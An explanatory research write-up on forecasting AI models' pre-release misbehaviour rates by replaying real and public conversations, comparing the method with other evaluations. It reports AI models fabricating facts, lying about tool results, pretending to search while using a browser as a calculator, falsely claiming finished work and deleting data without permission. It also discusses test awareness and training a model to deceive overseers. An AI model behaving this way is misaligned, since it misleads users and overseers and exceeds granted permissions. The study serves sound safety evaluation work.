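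### How a forecast is made and checked

The method, Deployment Simulation, uses conversations with an old model $Y$ to predict the behaviour of a new model $X$:

1. The researchers draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent conversations with $Y$. They keep each conversation up to the sampled message and delete the rest.
2. The new model $X$ writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
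3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and freeze the instructions for the grader, a GPT-5 model that checks each reply for each kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, $r(X \to Y)$.
5. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with $X$, which gives the real rate $r(X)$.

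A forecast's error is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller, so a forecast of 5 or 20 for an actual rate of 10 is wrong by a factor of two.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of its three predecessors. Of the 20 behaviours they tracked, 11 concern harmful or sensitive content, such as hate or encouraging delusions, and the other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty or evasion, such as inventing a tool's results.

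Using one frozen grader makes the forecast comparable with the rate measured after release, but a match between them does not show that either is accurate. If the grader misses half of all violent replies both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate while the true rate is twice as high.

### Predicting whether a failure becomes more common

OpenAI's system cards include a test called Challenging Prompts, which uses real user prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared it with their simulation on nine kinds of harmful content over three releases, for a total of 27 cases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), while Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%), close to the 50% expected by chance.

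The published case-by-case results make the gap between the simulation and Challenging Prompts look less certain. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation is right in nine cases out of ten and Challenging Prompts in seven. Across all cases, the simulation was right and Challenging Prompts wrong in five, and the reverse never happened. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would still occur about 6% of the time.

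In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine times. The forum post attributes the 92% to the GPT-5.4 study, but only four of the 13 cases come from that release. For GPT-5.4, each method was right on seven of the nine kinds of content.

The failure rate on hard prompts can rise even as the rate in actual use falls. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, the failure rate on challenging prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in actual use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies. This can happen when a model gets worse at the few requests in a difficult test but better at the milder ones that most users send. A shop would have the same problem if it tested each new customer service bot only on chats in which the previous bot had wrongly given a refund.

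Challenging Prompts come from real users, and OpenAI selected them for difficulty. The study did not compare its forecasts with conversations written by attacker models, so it is only indirect evidence about how well such conversations predict real failure rates.

### The no-change forecast

It takes much less effort to forecast that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this forecast for GPT-5.4, but the simulation did not. The table below gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 behaviours. The last column converts results on Challenging Prompts into a rate, using the relationship between the two in earlier models.

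| Behaviour | Real rate | Simulation | No change | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | 18.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 23.7 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 13.3 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | not tested |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | not tested |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | not tested |

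The simulation came closer than the no-change forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours. The registered test, however, used the average of a statistical penalty. If the grader flags $K$ of $N$ real replies and the forecast rate was $p$, the penalty is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\left[K \ln p + (N-K)\ln(1-p)\right].$$

This penalty is smallest when $p$ equals the observed rate, and it gives heavy weight to common behaviours. The simulation incurred a larger penalty on fabricated facts, where it was wrong by a factor of 2.5, than on calculator hacking, where it was wrong by a factor of 21. Without fabricated facts, its average penalty would have been lower than that of the no-change forecast.

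The researchers registered the old model's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, a copying error that made the no-change forecast look much worse. Correcting this error alone put the no-change forecast ahead on the average penalty.

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The first forecasts were not significantly better than the no-change forecast ($p = 0.64$) or Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.13$). The second set clearly beat Challenging Prompts ($p = 0.006$), but the researchers later found a mistake in their calculation of that baseline. The corrected result is borderline ($p = 0.047$), and they say it should not count as confirmation.

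Challenging Prompts were also at a disadvantage in this second comparison. To convert the results on these prompts into rates, the researchers fitted a two-parameter line to data from only three earlier models, separately for each kind of content. GPT-5.4 failed on none of the prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line gave a rate of 0.7, but the real rate was 11.4.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), an overview of the research, reports that the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5 for the no-change forecast too. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of that correlation reflects lasting differences between behaviours, such as models fabricating facts far more often than they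 support extremism. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation works out at about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the no-change forecast.

The simulation had a smaller error than the no-change forecast for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. This split favours the simulation, because a no-change forecast must be wrong by at least that factor for every behaviour in the first group, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will be in it. Still, developers make forecasts mainly to catch changes, which a no-change forecast cannot do.

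### Where the errors come from

Calculator hacking is when a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. A developer who relied on that forecast would have expected the behaviour almost to disappear, but it became three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

To find out why forecasts fail, Williams and colleagues ran a second simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to the openings of its own real conversations. This splits the forecast error into two factors:

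$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)} \times \frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)} .$$

The first factor is the effect of using conversations with the wrong model. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures how far the simulated environment differs from the product.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator hacking error. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a problem they have since corrected. This diagnosis is encouraging because a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

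Users and products also change while a model is in service. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Some of that variation came from OpenAI's own updates, such as new system prompts. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent ones would have worked better.

The simulation can also reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of simulated replies would have found it before release. However, this is only one example, the researchers checked it afterwards, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and their audit of real conversations found none. At that rate, 700,000 conversations would contain about 20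 cases on average, and the researchers assumed that the audit would detect any behaviour with at least ten cases.

### Replaying public chats

Outside testers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can replay conversations from the public WildChat dataset. Williams and colleagues had three models write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. The average error in the predicted rates was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. They also used the WildChat results to predict which of two models would show a given behaviour less often, and were right 63.9% of the time.

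*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) compares failure rates predicted by replaying WildChat conversations with the real rates for five OpenAI models. About 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, even though WildChat's users had talked to much older models. This is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one, but not to detect a doubling in a failure's rate. The replays also reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although no user in WildChat had seen a model do it.

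Predictions were much worse for six agent-related behaviours, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. In the WildChat sample, about two thirds of conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. A model has few chances to misreport a long task in such conversations.

It is unclear how much worse the predictions were for these six behaviours. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for them as for the others, but an average error of only 3.6 for the eight misalignment behaviours, which include the same six. An error can't be smaller than 1, so six errors of 37 or more would give an average of at least 28 across the eight. The two figures probably come from different calculations, perhaps because one adjusts for behaviours that never occurred in the sample. In a separate statistical test, predictions were also significantly worse for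 the agent-related behaviours.

Outside testers usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding that reasoning from the grader raised the average error of the misalignment predictions from 3.6 to 4.0. The predictions worsened most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing what the model was unsure about.

### Why Petri and WildChat rank models alike

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. They sent the models 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking with scores from Petri. The Petri scores came from a chart that Jan Leike of Anthropic published in January 2026, and Sheahan and Carroll had to identify some of the models on it by their release dates.

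Eleven models appeared in both sets. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when they are identical, was 0.973, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order in both. If there were no ties, moving one model two places would make the rankings identical.

This is surprising because the tests have so little in common. Petri's conversations are artificial, long and about high stakes, while WildChat's are real, short and mostly mundane. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not know which is right:

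- Everyday replies may reveal something general about a model's safety that also governs how it behaves when the stakes are high.
- Petri's overall score may largely reflect ordinary faults, such as making things up or complying too readily. Both tests would then measure general quality, and the agreement would say little about rare and serious misbehaviour.

To distinguish between the two explanations, a tester could rank the models only on the serious behaviours in Petri's score, such as deceiving users or undermining oversight, and compare that ranking with the one from WildChat. If the agreement disappeared, that would favour the second explanation. If it remained, the tester would still have to rule out a simpler cause. Newer models tend to score better on both tests, so the rankings may agree only because both roughly follow release order. Comparing models released at about the same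 time would reduce this problem.

An experiment would be more decisive. Researchers could train a copy of a model to deceive its overseers in high-stakes situations while leaving its everyday replies unchanged. The WildChat result should then barely change. If Petri's overall score also barely changed, the score would mostly be measuring ordinary faults. Training a second copy only to make up more facts would show how much that fault alone can lower the Petri score.

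Sheahan and Carroll warn that GPT-5.4 may have favoured OpenAI's models when it judged the replies. Using o3 as the judge gave almost the same order, but OpenAI also made o3. The comparison is also between two tests and includes no data from real use. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's models separately for each behaviour, the average correlation between WildChat and real use was only 0.57. That comparison is harder because it covers only five models from one company, which differ less than models from four companies do.

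### Forecasts since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has not always been able to check them. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates of harmful content from replayed conversations with GPT-5.4. In the card for GPT-5.6, it explained that it had since changed its simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 estimates with the real rates. A developer can check a forecast only if it keeps running the old measuring procedure alongside the new one.

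For GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, OpenAI forecast about 30% fewer false claims of finished work and 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty. It compared simulations of the new model and GPT-5.5 to get these figures. If the simulated environment halves the rate of some behaviour for both models, the predicted percentage change is still correct. This helps explain how the simulation could often predict the direction of change correctly for earlier models while getting the rates wrong.

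The GPT-5.6 card also includes a check on coding agents. Simulations based on OpenAI employees' work predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of the model, it saw an increase of similar size. This is good evidence that replays can predict agent failures, at least for the same group of users doing similar work.

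For the next model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Serious flags fell from 73 with GPT-5.6 Sol to 34 with Astra, a difference too large to plausibly be chance. However, Astra's reasoning showed awareness that the task might be a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. Excluding tasks in which either model showed such awareness gave a similar reduction, which suggests that stated awareness does not explain the improvement.

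### How close this comes to forecasting misuse

Three of the behaviours in Williams and colleagues' study are close to deliberate misuse: help with violent crime, help with other crime, and support for extremist causes. Over the three releases, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in eight of nine cases, while Challenging Prompts did so in two. The simulation's forecasts for both kinds of crime were almost exact for GPT-5.4. It did much worse for GPT-5.2, predicting that 6.2 replies per 100,000 would help with violent crime when the real rate was 24.9. Nine cases are too few to show that replays forecast misuse reliably, but there is no sign that replays do worse on these behaviours than on others.

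But the grader records what the model wrote, not why the user asked. A novelist and a burglar may receive the same reply about picking a lock. If novelists are far more common, the forecast will mostly reflect replies to them, and it could be accurate even if the new model had become much more useful to burglars.

The sample also leaves out many places where misuse is likely. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, business accounts, people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and all use through Codex or other companies' software. Someone planning a fraud has a reason to choose a temporary chat. Excluding coding agents also matters, because most of the accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity had misused one.

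Even when the sample includes an attack, the simulation regenerates only one reply, so it cannot show what the attacker would have tried next against the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's estimates. That may be because most failures in ordinary traffic don't depend on a user who keeps trying, in which case the finding would not apply to attacks.

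Serious misuse may also be too rare to appear at all. OpenAI says that its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and presents them as a supplement to adversarial testing. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. This correction requires knowing how likely each conversation was to be picked, which a company knows for conversations from its own logs but not for those an attacker model invented.

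A company could still use invented conversations to forecast misuse. It could take the openings of conversations from banned accounts, have an attacker model continue them with the unreleased model, and record how often the attacker gets useful help. After release, it would measure how often newly banned accounts got such help. This check would be weaker than the one for ordinary failures, because attackers have reasons to avoid being counted. If the measured rate were lower than the forecast, the model might be safer than expected, or the most successful attackers might have moved to another company's model or escaped detection.
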